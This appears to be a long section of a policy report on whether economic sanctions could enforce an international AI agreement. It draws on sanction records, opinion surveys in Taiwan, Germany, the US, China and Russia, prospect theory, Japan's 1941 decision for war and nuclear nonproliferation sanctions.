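Great powers are rarely the targets of sanctions in Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's data. The United States imposed about 70% of the sanctions, mostly on much smaller economies. In one exception, President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980 after it invaded Afghanistan. The Soviets bought grain elsewhere, notably from Argentina. American farmers objected, and President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981 while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

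### An AI dispute that both sides rate as vital

Success rates give a rough ceiling for *Δp*, the amount by which sanctions raise the chance of compliance, because some Targets would have complied anyway. A Taiwan blockade would cost the United States 3.3% of GDP. If *Δp* is 30%, the success rate for major demands, that loss is worth accepting when the Stakes exceed 11% of a year's GDP. If *Δp* is 5%, close to Pape's rate, the Stakes must exceed 66%. But the past rates come mostly from weaker Targets, and a major power that believed its future depended on AI would probably yield less than 5% of the time. If *Δp* is 1%, the Stakes must be more than three times a year's GDP, which only the dominance or catastrophe belief could plausibly justify.

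These figures measure compliance, so the success rate of denial needs a separate estimate. The closest category is sanctions meant to weaken the Target's military, which includes the blockades of the two world wars and the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. Only 9 of those 29 cases succeeded, about the same share as for other major demands. The best reason to expect a higher rate for AI chips is that their supply chain is more concentrated than any those Senders controlled. But the past cases don't support the claim that denial is generally more reliable than coercion.

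## Surveys and survey experiments: what people say they would pay

Records of past sanctions show what Senders paid, which may be far less than the most they would have paid. Researchers can ask about that maximum directly in a survey. In a survey experiment, they can also give new information to one randomly chosen group, so that any difference between the groups' answers beyond what chance would produce comes from that information.

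### Taiwan: paying to keep a lead in chips

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) tested whether a rival's progress makes people more willing to pay for a technological lead. He surveyed 2,501 people in Taiwan between 31 May and 20 June 2024, using a university's online panel with quotas for age, gender and district.

All respondents read that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that many people think this helps protect it from external threats. The control group read nothing else. The other groups also read that either China or the United States was spending billions on its own chip industry, and that international experts thought that country could overtake Taiwan as soon as 2029 or, in another version, 2034. Singer then asked everyone whether they would support restricting chip exports if doing so raised the cost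 of living by 10%.

About half of the control group said yes, compared with 59% of those who read the warning about China. After adjusting for party and age, Singer estimates that this warning added 7 to 9 percentage points. The warning about the United States made no significant difference.

His explanation is that people see an adversary's progress as a threat to their security, but not an ally's. Respondents didn't offer to pay more to keep the United States from catching up, though they had a plausible reason to. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries' need for their chips gives those countries a reason to defend Taiwan, and in the same survey 40% chose it as the factor most likely to bring the United States to Taiwan's aid. If the United States made its own chips, it would have less reason to help. Respondents' willingness to pay more thus depended on which country was catching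 up. This fits Drezner's model, in which governments care more about relative losses to states they expect to fight.

The gap between parties was much larger than the effect of the warning. In the control group, Singer's model predicts that 69% of voters for the governing Democratic Progressive Party would accept the price rise, compared with 41% of voters for the opposition Kuomintang. Acceptance was also higher among people aged 70 or over (66%) than among those in their twenties (47%). Singer didn't randomly assign party or age, so these gaps may have other causes. Still, they suggest that an election could change a democracy's Cost tolerance more than a warning about a rival could.

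I would not take the level of support at face value, and neither does Singer.

A 10% rise in prices would cut the real value of an unchanged income by about 9%, almost twice the initial loss Baqaee and colleagues estimated for Germany after a sudden break with China. Half of Taiwan's adults would probably not accept such a loss for an export restriction. Singer acknowledges that respondents may not be able to picture a 10% rise, and uses the number mainly to compare groups. The warnings also didn't change how much of their income people said they would invest in TSMC shares, except perhaps among governing-party voters.

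Only two thirds of the people who read a warning could later name the country in it, so the effect might have been larger if everyone had absorbed the warning. But the effect of the China warning was weaker when Singer sorted people by the exact price rise they would accept. He also calls Taiwan an extreme case, because its chip lead rests on essentially one company and its survival may depend on that lead. Few Senders would think their survival might depend on an AI agreement.

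### Paying to sanction Russia

In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, researchers surveyed 2,007 Germans about sanctions. Each respondent first estimated their household's monthly spending on heating, electricity and transport, which averaged a little over €300. They then saw six packages of sanctions with randomly varied features and, for each, moved a slider between €0 and €150 to show the largest monthly increase in energy costs at which they would still support it.

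The average answer was just over €30 a month. If all of Germany's roughly 41 million households paid that, the total would be about €15 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP. Even if every household paid the slider's maximum, the total would be less than 2% of GDP. The survey therefore couldn't have recorded a willingness to bear the 5% loss estimated for a break with China. It also covered only household energy bills.

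The Germans' figure is far below the loss that half of Singer's control group accepted. The two countries' Stakes differ, but so do the survey questions. Singer asked respondents to accept or reject a single large number, whereas the Germans chose their own number on a scale that started at zero.

The features of a package changed the price modestly:

| Change in the package | Change in the average monthly payment |
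|---|---|
| Oil imports from Russia fall by 50% instead of 10% | +€3.38 |
| Oil imports from Russia fall by 90% instead of 10% | More than +€6 |
| Germany seizes the assets of Russian oligarchs | +€4.74 |
| More Russian unemployment, with oligarchs' assets seized | +€1.48 |
| More Russian unemployment, without seizing assets | −€0.80 |

The researchers conclude that Germans would accept harm to ordinary Russians only if the elite suffered too, but the gap between the last two rows is significant only at the 10% level. For an AI agreement, this would favour measures that visibly hurt the company and officials behind the violation over a tariff that mostly hurts factory workers.

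### Paying to sanction China

The political scientist Paul Musgrave estimated support for sanctions at different prices using contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay for something without a market price. In a 2022 experiment, Americans were willing to pay substantially more for sanctions on Russia that were likely to succeed. Support fell substantially as the cost rose, and people explaining their answers in their own words gave moral reasons less often at higher costs.

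The first of these results fits the Cost tolerance formula, which multiplies the Stakes by the chance of success. It also means that a Target that looks determined may reduce the Sender's public support as well as its chance of success. The finding about moral reasons suggests that the argument "they broke the rules" would be less persuasive when enforcement is expensive.

In another of Musgrave's experiments, about a crisis over Taiwan, Americans refused to accept any kind of economic cost to sanction China. This is the most discouraging survey result for anyone who hopes that voters would pay to enforce an AI agreement, because it involves the most likely Sender and the hardest Target. Such a crisis would also threaten the supply of AI chips, and so the American lead in AI, but respondents may not have thought of that. The experiment doesn't show what Americans would say if they believed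 that the lead was decisive, or that China was about to build something dangerous.

*US Public and Economic Coercion* (2025) proposes an experiment that could show whether Americans would pay more to pressure a rival than an ally. In this constrained choice experiment, respondents would choose within limits on economic coercion of China and Canada. The February 2026 version also varies whether the policy is called sanctions or tariffs. The paper is a Stage 1 registered report, which presents the study's design before data collection, so it has no results.

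If Americans would pay more against China than against Canada, that would extend Singer's finding to a much larger economy. The first version, from March 2025, included a plan to vary whether respondents read an explicit discussion of domestic costs. That comparison would have been more useful here, because a government enforcing an AI agreement couldn't hide the costs for long.

### Would the Target's public endure sanctions?

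The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade with United States* (2026) reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults that the centre conducted with Emory University between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. It found that 62% wanted their government to retaliate if the United States started a trade war, even if retaliating harmed China's economy.

The survey also asked how China should respond to continued American restrictions on chip exports:

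- 40% chose restricting rare earth exports.
- 35% chose investing more in China's own chip industry.
- 21% chose getting around the restrictions through third countries.
- 4% chose direct negotiations with the United States.

Hardly anyone chose negotiating, the closest of these options to giving way. Only 5% of the Chinese respondents thought their government would end up making great concessions on trade, while 57% expected a balanced agreement and 29% expected great concessions from the United States.

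These answers don't measure how much loss people would accept, because the question about retaliation didn't specify an amount. Respondents may have had a small loss in mind, since 49% expected China's economy to keep growing if both sides kept high tariffs, though most of that group expected slow growth. Some people may also hesitate to contradict their government in a survey run through a Chinese company. The chip question didn't mention AI or an agreement that China had signed.

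Russians have lived under heavy sanctions for years, so they know more about the cost. Smeltz, El Baz and Volkov, in *Russians Rather Endure Sanctions than Concede Ukraine War*, found that most want Russia to keep pursuing an independent foreign policy despite sanctions. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, reported in *Perception of Western sanctions against Russia* (2026) that 73% of respondents said Russia should "continue its policy despite the sanctions".

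The minority in favour of compromise was larger among people who said sanctions had hurt them or the country. In a Levada Center survey from 15 to 23 January 2026, 34% of people who had personally had problems because of sanctions wanted Russia to seek compromise and make concessions. The figure was 46% among those who thought sanctions were significantly harming the country. This gives some support to the idea that sanctions make people more willing to compromise, but the causation could run the other way. Russians who already oppose the war, or who disapprove of Vladimir Putin (43% of whom favoured compromise), may be more willing to admit that sanctions hurt.

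Prolonged pressure can also make a Target's people less willing to trust a Sender's offer to stop. As economic and political coercion from Beijing grew, more people in Taiwan supported resisting it, and fewer believed that Beijing would keep its promises of restraint. A Sender would face the same problem if the people it sanctioned expected it to keep their country behind in AI whatever they did.

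### Leading in AI or making it safe

Americans say that leadership in AI matters, but how strongly depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 or over were more likely to do so than those under 30 (56% against 26%).

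RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) seems to show much stronger support than Pew's survey, but the difference may come from how the answers were grouped. In spring 2025, 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. For concern about a Chinese lead, the share at 6 or higher was also 72%. RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a "must-win" competition. But a 6 is only just above the middle of the scale, and may mean about the same as Pew's "somewhat important". If so, the two surveys agree fairly well, since 77% of Pew's respondents thought leadership was at least somewhat important.

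Neither question asks whether an AI lead would be decisive, so neither measures the dominance belief. People may want their country to lead for other reasons, such as jobs or pride. In RAND's survey, people who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND takes this to mean that the worry reflects general attitudes to China.

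In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. People who think China is ahead might oppose a cap on training that would freeze its lead, or might welcome sanctions that slowed China down.

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports polls that made people choose between leadership and safety. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. A year earlier, most voters had also wanted to keep that lead and slow China's AI development. So people who rate leadership as important may still give some of it up. But these rules were domestic, and a voter who would accept slower American progress for safety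 might not accept higher prices to make China slow down too.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI regulation, tested the effect of wording in June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels, with a margin of error of about four points. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking. Many of the questions offered a choice between two policies, and the same policy could win or lose depending on the other one:

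| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

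A temporary ban on more powerful AI, lasting until research proved such systems safe, had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. Support for enforcing an AI agreement would probably also depend on the alternative offered. Sanctions might look attractive next to doing nothing or bombing a data centre, and unattractive next to a negotiated settlement, so a government could quote whichever comparison suited it.

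Two of the survey's statements come closest to the catastrophe belief. In response to the first, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. In response to the second, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Neither statement mentions a cost. People also tend to agree with statements put to them in this form, and the second combines two claims, so someone might accept only one of them.

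Among 15 measures, coordinating with allies on AI standards had the least support in both parties, at 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans. Export controls on AI to adversaries had more support, at 61% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans. Voters may like restricting a rival more than cooperating with the allies needed to make the restrictions work.

Prices and rival policies can reduce support in other areas as well. Researchers presented tariffs as one of several policies of a possible German government or a British candidate, instead of asking about tariffs alone. Respondents consistently preferred other economic policies, even when the tariffs were a response to American actions. The researchers concluded that direct polls overstate how much the public wants tariffs. Sanctions for an AI violation would also have to compete with voters' other priorities.

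### Experiments on beliefs about AI

Before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried to change Americans' beliefs about an AI race directly. Their 2018 experiment appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a research group that studies AI governance. Everyone read that leading analysts thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

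- A security official urged heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed for AI to serve all of humanity.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if that worsened the arms race, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by a reported 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect, perhaps because everyone had already read about the race in the introduction.

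This is one of the few experiments to present something like both beliefs, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents in 2018 had never used a modern chatbot, and the articles warned of war between states, not of AI escaping human control. The experiment also didn't ask anyone to pay. Its most useful result for enforcement may be that Hawking's message had no clear effect, although it described the same danger as Musk's. An argument about catastrophe may change minds only when it comes from a particular person or in a particular form.

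In a more recent online experiment, participants imagined being the US president and learning that China's AI had begun rapidly improving itself. China planned to give the AI control of Chinese systems, including the military, within days or weeks. The president's security team unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and 38% of participants authorised it.

That figure is very weak evidence. The experiment had 42 participants, all from a Telegram channel for readers of an online forum that often discusses AI risk, and only about half of them read the scenario. The 38% represents about eight people, so the true share among similar readers could be anywhere from under 20% to about 60%. The scenario offered no option of sanctions, and the advisers' unanimity pushed people towards the strike. The other participants weren't asked about the strike, so the experiment can't show how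 much the crisis changed anyone's willingness to use force.

The experiment did compare the two groups' forecasts of cooperation between the United States and China on AI over the next 100 years. Those who read the scenario thought cooperation more likely. They gave a robust mutual pause, for example, an average probability of 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. A combined test found that differences this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.04), but this is weak evidence until a larger study replicates it.

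### From survey answers to government decisions

Stated payments may not measure how much money people would give up. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, an article in *Psychological Science*, asked people what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health or the environment. Across 16 issues, the average payment closely tracked a simple rating of how important the threat was. If people use euros to express how much they care, their answers can rank disputes but can't show how much a government could charge them.

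The German experiment shows the same pattern. Respondents would pay only about a fifth more to cut Russian oil imports by 90% than by 10%. If the amounts people offer rise this slowly as the benefit grows, surveys may also understate what they would pay when they think everything is at stake. A real emergency could therefore draw more support than surveys suggest, or much less once people had to pay.

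Governments decide whether to impose sanctions, and they weigh things that surveys of voters leave out, such as alliances and the risk of war. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that governments' willingness to sanction China over Taiwan depended heavily on how the crisis began, and would quickly disappear if Taiwan seemed to have started it. The idea of sanctioning China in advance, as a deterrent, was poorly received in Singapore, India and Germany.

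Governments that disagreed about whether a training run broke an AI agreement's rules would probably also disagree about sanctions, however much they feared AI. The best time to cut off chips is early, before the prohibited model has done any harm, but that is also when the measure looks most like the advance sanctions that those three countries disliked.

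## Experiments on loss and the fear of falling behind

The calculations so far have valued each result by itself. In the bargaining examples, a government that ended a dispute with a smaller AI programme cared how small it was, but not whether it had once been bigger. Most people instead compare results with a reference point, the situation they consider normal, and take risks to avoid falling below it that they wouldn't take to rise above it.

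The Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory on this pattern in 1979. In one of their hypothetical questions, 95 people chose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80% chance of 4,000. 80% of them chose the certain money, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When both sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, accepting a larger average loss for a chance of losing nothing.

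### The value function

The usual parameters come from a later experiment. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put a long series of choices between gambles and certain sums to 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. For a gain or loss of *x*, measured from the reference point, they estimated

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

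The exponent means each further unit matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 means a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The students typically wanted a chance of winning about $101 before accepting an equal chance of losing $50.

People also distort probabilities. The model replaces a probability *p* with a weight

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / [*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*]^(1/*c*)

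where *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This gives unlikely losses too much weight and likely ones too little. The typical student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a certain loss of $8, a 50% chance as equivalent to $42 and a 95% chance as equivalent to $84. So people overpay to remove a small risk, but when a large loss is already likely they gamble.

### One choice, two reference points

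Suppose a Target has an AI programme worth 100 to it, and a coalition demands that it shut down most of it. If the Target complies, it keeps a civilian remnant worth 40. If it defies the coalition, there is a 70% chance that a chip embargo destroys the whole programme and a 30% chance that it keeps everything. Defying leaves it with 30 on average, which is less than 40, so a government that went by averages would comply.

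A government that counts the programme as already its own sees a certain loss of 60 against a 70% chance of losing 100:

- Comply: −2.25 × 60^0.88 = −82.6
- Defy: 0.588 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) = −76.1

It defies. Now suppose the programme is still only a plan, so the government's reference point is having no programme. The final outcomes are the same, but it sees a certain gain of 40 against a 30% chance of gaining 100:

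- Comply: 40^0.88 = 25.7
- Defy: 0.318 × 100^0.88 = 18.3

It complies.

A Sender's choice depends on its reference point in the same way. Suppose its lead in AI is worth 50 to it, a violation will wipe out that lead, and sanctions have a 30% chance of saving it. By the formula from the start of the report, its Cost tolerance is 0.3 × 50 = 15. If the Sender counts the lead as its own, doing nothing is a certain loss of 50 and sanctions are a gamble that might avoid it, so it will pay up to about 21. If it has come to regard parity as normal, sanctions are a certain loss in exchange for a possible gain, and it will pay no more than about 8.

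| What the government compares outcomes with | Most the Target gives up, out of 100 | Most the Sender pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it goes by averages) | 70 | 15 |
| The programme or lead it already has | 55 | 21 |
| A world without that programme or lead | 73 | 8 |

In the middle row, which probably describes two powers that both have advanced AI, the Sender pays 40% more than the averages justify and the Target concedes about a fifth less. Fear of loss therefore makes sanctions more likely and compliance less likely, even if neither government's Stakes change.

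Going by the table, a coalition has a reason to agree on limits before anyone builds the prohibited systems, because giving up a plan hurts less than dismantling a working programme. The Sender also has another reason to act early, because its Cost tolerance could fall from 21 towards 8 if its leaders get used to the rival's new model over a year or two.

A government's reference point may also be its rival's position. If Chinese leaders think their country should be level with the United States, they would see a cap that froze both sides in place as a loss, while American leaders would see it as the status quo. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and almost any cap would be a loss relative to that goal.

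### Fear of a small chance of catastrophe

Overweighting small risks could make the catastrophe belief more powerful. If a disaster would cost the Sender 100 and sanctions would cut its probability from 10% to zero, the expected loss would fall by 10, so the Sender should pay up to 10. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, it would pay up to about 13. But if sanctions cut the probability from 50% to 40%, which reduces the expected loss by the same amount, it would pay only about 5.

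Sanctions are much more like the second case, because a violator may hide its project or find another supplier, so some risk remains. A Sender that expects a partial result will be less willing to pay than the size of the danger suggests, and may prefer preventive force simply because it seems certain to work. However, Tversky and Kahneman limit the pattern for small probabilities to outcomes that aren't extreme, so it may not hold when the outcome is the end of humanity.

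### Does the pattern hold outside the laboratory?

Ruggeri et al. (2020) repeated 17 of the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, using sums in local currency. The pooled answers matched the original findings for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that the theory rests on. At least 77% of the comparisons replicated in every country, including mainland China (259 people) and the United States (243). But in 77% of the tests by country, the effect was smaller than in 1979.

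The Target's choice above depends on the switch from caution about gains to gambling over losses. That switch replicated in only 73% of tests, while the other five effects replicated in every country. Most of the failures came from a comparison between chances of 20% and 25%. People were nearly indifferent between its options, for both gains and losses, so there was no preference to reverse. The comparison between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000 replicated in all 19 countries. That comparison is more relevant here because a Target facing an embargo thinks a large loss is likely.

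The general public may also be less averse to loss than the 25 students were. *A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population* (Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen, 2010) measured the same functions in a representative sample of 1,935 people and confirmed the laboratory findings, but with a flatter curve than older methods had suggested. Estimates of the loss factor in other studies range from about 1.4 to 2.6. At 1.4, the Sender that regards parity as normal would pay about 13 instead of 8. The Sender defending its lead would still pay 21, because both of its options are losses and the factor cancels out.

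Politicians decide on sanctions, so experiments with them are more useful here than experiments with students or the general public. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament hypothetical political decisions and standard gambles for real money. The MPs departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. The Dutch parliament has 225 members in its two houses, so no such sample could be large.

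Sheffer et al. (2017) ran decision experiments with sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone as non-politicians to the usual departures from rational choice. Whether a choice was described as a gain or a loss strongly affected the risks the politicians took. They were also more inclined than non-politicians to keep investing in a failing course of action and to stick with a policy described as the status quo. Researchers often test the effect of gain or loss wording with questions like the one Sheffer and Loewen (2019) put to 139 MPs, who were asked to choose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a 33% chance that nobody would die and a 66% chance that 600 would.

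Two other studies had results between these. *How politicians make decisions under risk* (Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero, 2007) found that political experience did not remove framing effects. An earlier version of the paper reported that politicians were less cautious than students about gains and less willing to gamble over losses. *In a league of their own* (Vis and Stolwijk) compared Dutch local politicians with students and found that they mostly decided alike, differing only in specific circumstances. So politicians are probably not immune to framing effects, but the findings conflict on whether they are more or less susceptible than their voters, and none of the studies covered sanctions.

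### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States, set off by an embargo, is a standard example of a government gambling to avoid a loss. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. When its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt froze its assets in the United States, which soon stopped all American oil exports to Japan. Britain did the same, as did the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the oil of the East Indies. The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, and its conditions for resuming trade included Japanese withdrawal from China and Indochina.

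Japan's leaders discussed the consequences of refusing. At the end of July, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the oil would last two years in peace or eighteen months in war, and that he wasn't sure Japan could win. In October he told ministers that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. Planners expected to lose 800,000 to one million tons of shipping a year in a war and thought shipyards could replace enough of it. American forces sank nearly four million tons in 1944 alone. The US economy was at least five times as large as Japan's and made more than ten times as much steel.

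On 1 November ministers and military chiefs debated whether to endure the embargo, go to war at once, or negotiate to a deadline while preparing for war. The finance minister, Okinori Kaya, asked whether the American fleet would attack if Japan did nothing for three years. Nagano put the chances at 50-50 and said it would be easier to fight now. The meeting chose to negotiate until the end of the month. Four days later the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, told the emperor's conference that the military would run out of oil in two years and that Japan would become a "third-class nation" if it sat tight. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and about three million Japanese died in the war.

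Prospect theory offers an explanation for Japan's decision to go to war in 1941. Tojo and his colleagues treated the conquests in China as Japan's own, so withdrawal was a certain loss and war was a gamble that might avoid it. Tojo had told the cabinet in October that yielding would destroy the gains of the China war, endanger Manchuria and undermine Japanese rule in Korea. Yet Japan had held most of its conquests in China for less than four years. If Tojo had compared Japan after withdrawal with the Japan of 1936, already a great power, the loss would have seemed much smaller. The economic historian Kuniaki Makino has argued that accurate reports of American superiority may even have made war more attractive, because they made decline look certain and left a gamble as the only way out.

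The rival explanation is that Japan's leaders made a rational calculation from a terrible position. Their navy expected its strength to fall from about 70% of the American navy's in late 1941 to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. By the logic of preventive war, 1941 was a better time to fight than 1943. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1988 that the records show a long and painful debate between two repugnant options, not a rush to national suicide.

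The two explanations make similar predictions. Suppose that total defeat would mean a loss of 100 for Japan and that its leaders gave war a 20% chance of success, an assumed figure because they agreed on none. If they compared average losses, they would fight if accepting the American terms meant a loss of more than 80. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, they would fight if it meant a loss of more than about 63. Prospect theory is needed to explain the war only if they put the loss from yielding between 63 and 80, and Tojo's speeches suggest that he put it close to the loss from defeat. The theory may be more useful for explaining why he put it so high.

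Japan's case is therefore only weak evidence for prospect theory, but it is a strong warning about sanctions. The embargo threatened to exhaust Japan's oil, which gave Tojo a deadline whether he was loss-averse or rational. He went to war while Japan still had oil. A Target running short of AI chips might hurry in the same way, although Iran put up with its arms embargo.

### Objections

The most common criticism of prospect theory in international politics is that a historian can choose the reference point after learning what happened, and so explain any gamble as a response to a loss and any caution as a response to a gain. Historians can avoid this by fixing the reference point from evidence that predates the decision, such as how long the state has held the thing in dispute and whether its leaders have called it a national achievement. This works reasonably well for Japan, whose ministers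 talked about the gains in China as theirs before they chose war. It is harder for AI, because Chinese leaders could plausibly measure a cap against today's programme, parity with the United States or the 2030 goal.

Linde and Vis also found that votes seemed to matter more than policy in setting the MPs' reference points. An elected leader who is behind in the polls might therefore gamble on harsh sanctions whether or not the country's AI lead is in danger, and one who is comfortably ahead might let a violation pass. Japan's ministers faced no such election, but they knew that naval officers had assassinated a prime minister in 1932 and that army rebels had killed two former prime ministers in 1936. For them, yielding to the United States could therefore have been a personal loss as well as a national one.

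It is also unclear whether findings about individuals carry over to governments. Ministers discuss a decision for weeks, and any of them can describe a "loss" differently, as Kaya tried to do when he asked whether the Americans would really attack. Discussion helps only if somebody starts from a different reference point. In Tokyo the army would not consider giving up China, and the ministers who doubted the war eventually agreed to it. A coalition of Senders is more likely to include governments with different reference points, since some would have no AI lead to lose.

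The weakest part of the evidence is that laboratory experiments use small sums. Tversky and Kahneman reply that payment seldom changes people's choices, and cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, students valued a 5% chance of winning at about three times its expected value. But they showed little caution about likely gains, and they could only win money. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with losses, since no university would let researchers take that much money from students.

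## Sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons

A government that wants nuclear weapons usually thinks it needs them to survive. Since 1970, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has prohibited most governments from acquiring them. It lets five members keep their weapons and requires the others to admit inspectors. Sanctions against states that sought the weapons anyway are the closest precedent for punishing a violation of an AI agreement, because in both cases the Target thinks the technology is decisive and an agreement prohibits it.

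The NPT contains no penalties, so the UN Security Council or individual governments, above all the United States, decide whether to punish anyone. Members can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would in January 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so sanctions against them enforced American policy rather than a treaty commitment.

### Miller's study

Nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have begun one since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the political scientist. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) attributes much of this decline to the threat of American sanctions. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, his own dataset of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

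Miller argues that a threat of sanctions works if it is credible and the target state depends on the United States through trade, economic and military aid, or American troops in the country. Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, with laws that cut off aid to states that took certain steps towards a bomb. Miller finds that since then, more dependent states have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and only insulated, inward-looking regimes have done so.

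Sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes that had already started succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* with his reply. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

The threat of sanctions can work even when the sanctions themselves fail. Suppose forty states are considering a bomb, and its value to them is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Sanctions would impose a loss of 60 on each of the twenty dependent states and 10 on each of the twenty insulated ones. If everyone expects the sanctions, 12 dependent states and 2 insulated ones never start. The other 26 go ahead, and sanctions fail against all of them because each already values the bomb more than the loss. Someone who counted only the sanctions that Senders imposed would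 find a success rate of zero, although the threat had prevented 14 programmes.

If all forty states valued the bomb three times as much, the same threat would prevent only about 5 programmes. So believing that a technology is decisive weakens deterrence as well as coercion.

Miller allows that imposed sanctions can work when the target has misjudged something, as Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz also argue. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws, and didn't expect to be punished. Iraq and, for a time, Iran expected American sanctions but faced much broader ones.

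The NPT also came into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group a few years later. Miller replies in Saunders and colleagues that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the NPT already existed. He adds that the suppliers' controls should have held back every country, but the countries that stopped starting programmes were America's friends. Dependence on the United States still matters in his regressions when he controls for NPT membership.

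His measure of dependence raises a different problem. A country that hosts American troops has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington, but it also has less need for its own bomb, so some allies may have held back because they felt safe. The threat to withdraw troops also isn't an economic sanction, and few Senders could make a similar threat over AI.

### Why Washington threatened its friends

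Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened other countries, including allies, over nuclear weapons, and it considered helping France acquire them. Miller's book attributes the later change in policy to two nuclear tests, China's in October 1964 and India's in May 1974, which convinced American officials that each new nuclear state would push others to follow. In 1963 US intelligence had judged that India probably wouldn't start a programme if China tested a bomb. Just after China's test, it put the chances that India would start one at "better than even". The United States then helped create the NPT, and after India's test Congress passed the sanctions laws.

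In this case, a change in belief about the stakes did make a Sender readier to act, but the effect faded. By 1969 President Richard Nixon showed little interest in nonproliferation, and only the Indian test revived it. The laws remained after the alarm faded, and they still constrain presidents. Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers in Saunders and colleagues, thinks the tests may instead have mattered because they exposed gaps in policy, since China's showed that a poor country could build a bomb and India's that civilian technology could help. On either reading, governments alarmed by an AI incident might have only a few years to write penalties into law.

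### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. The South Korean government agreed to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger US financing for South Korea's nuclear power stations and the wider security relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Neither South Korea nor the United States lost significant trade.

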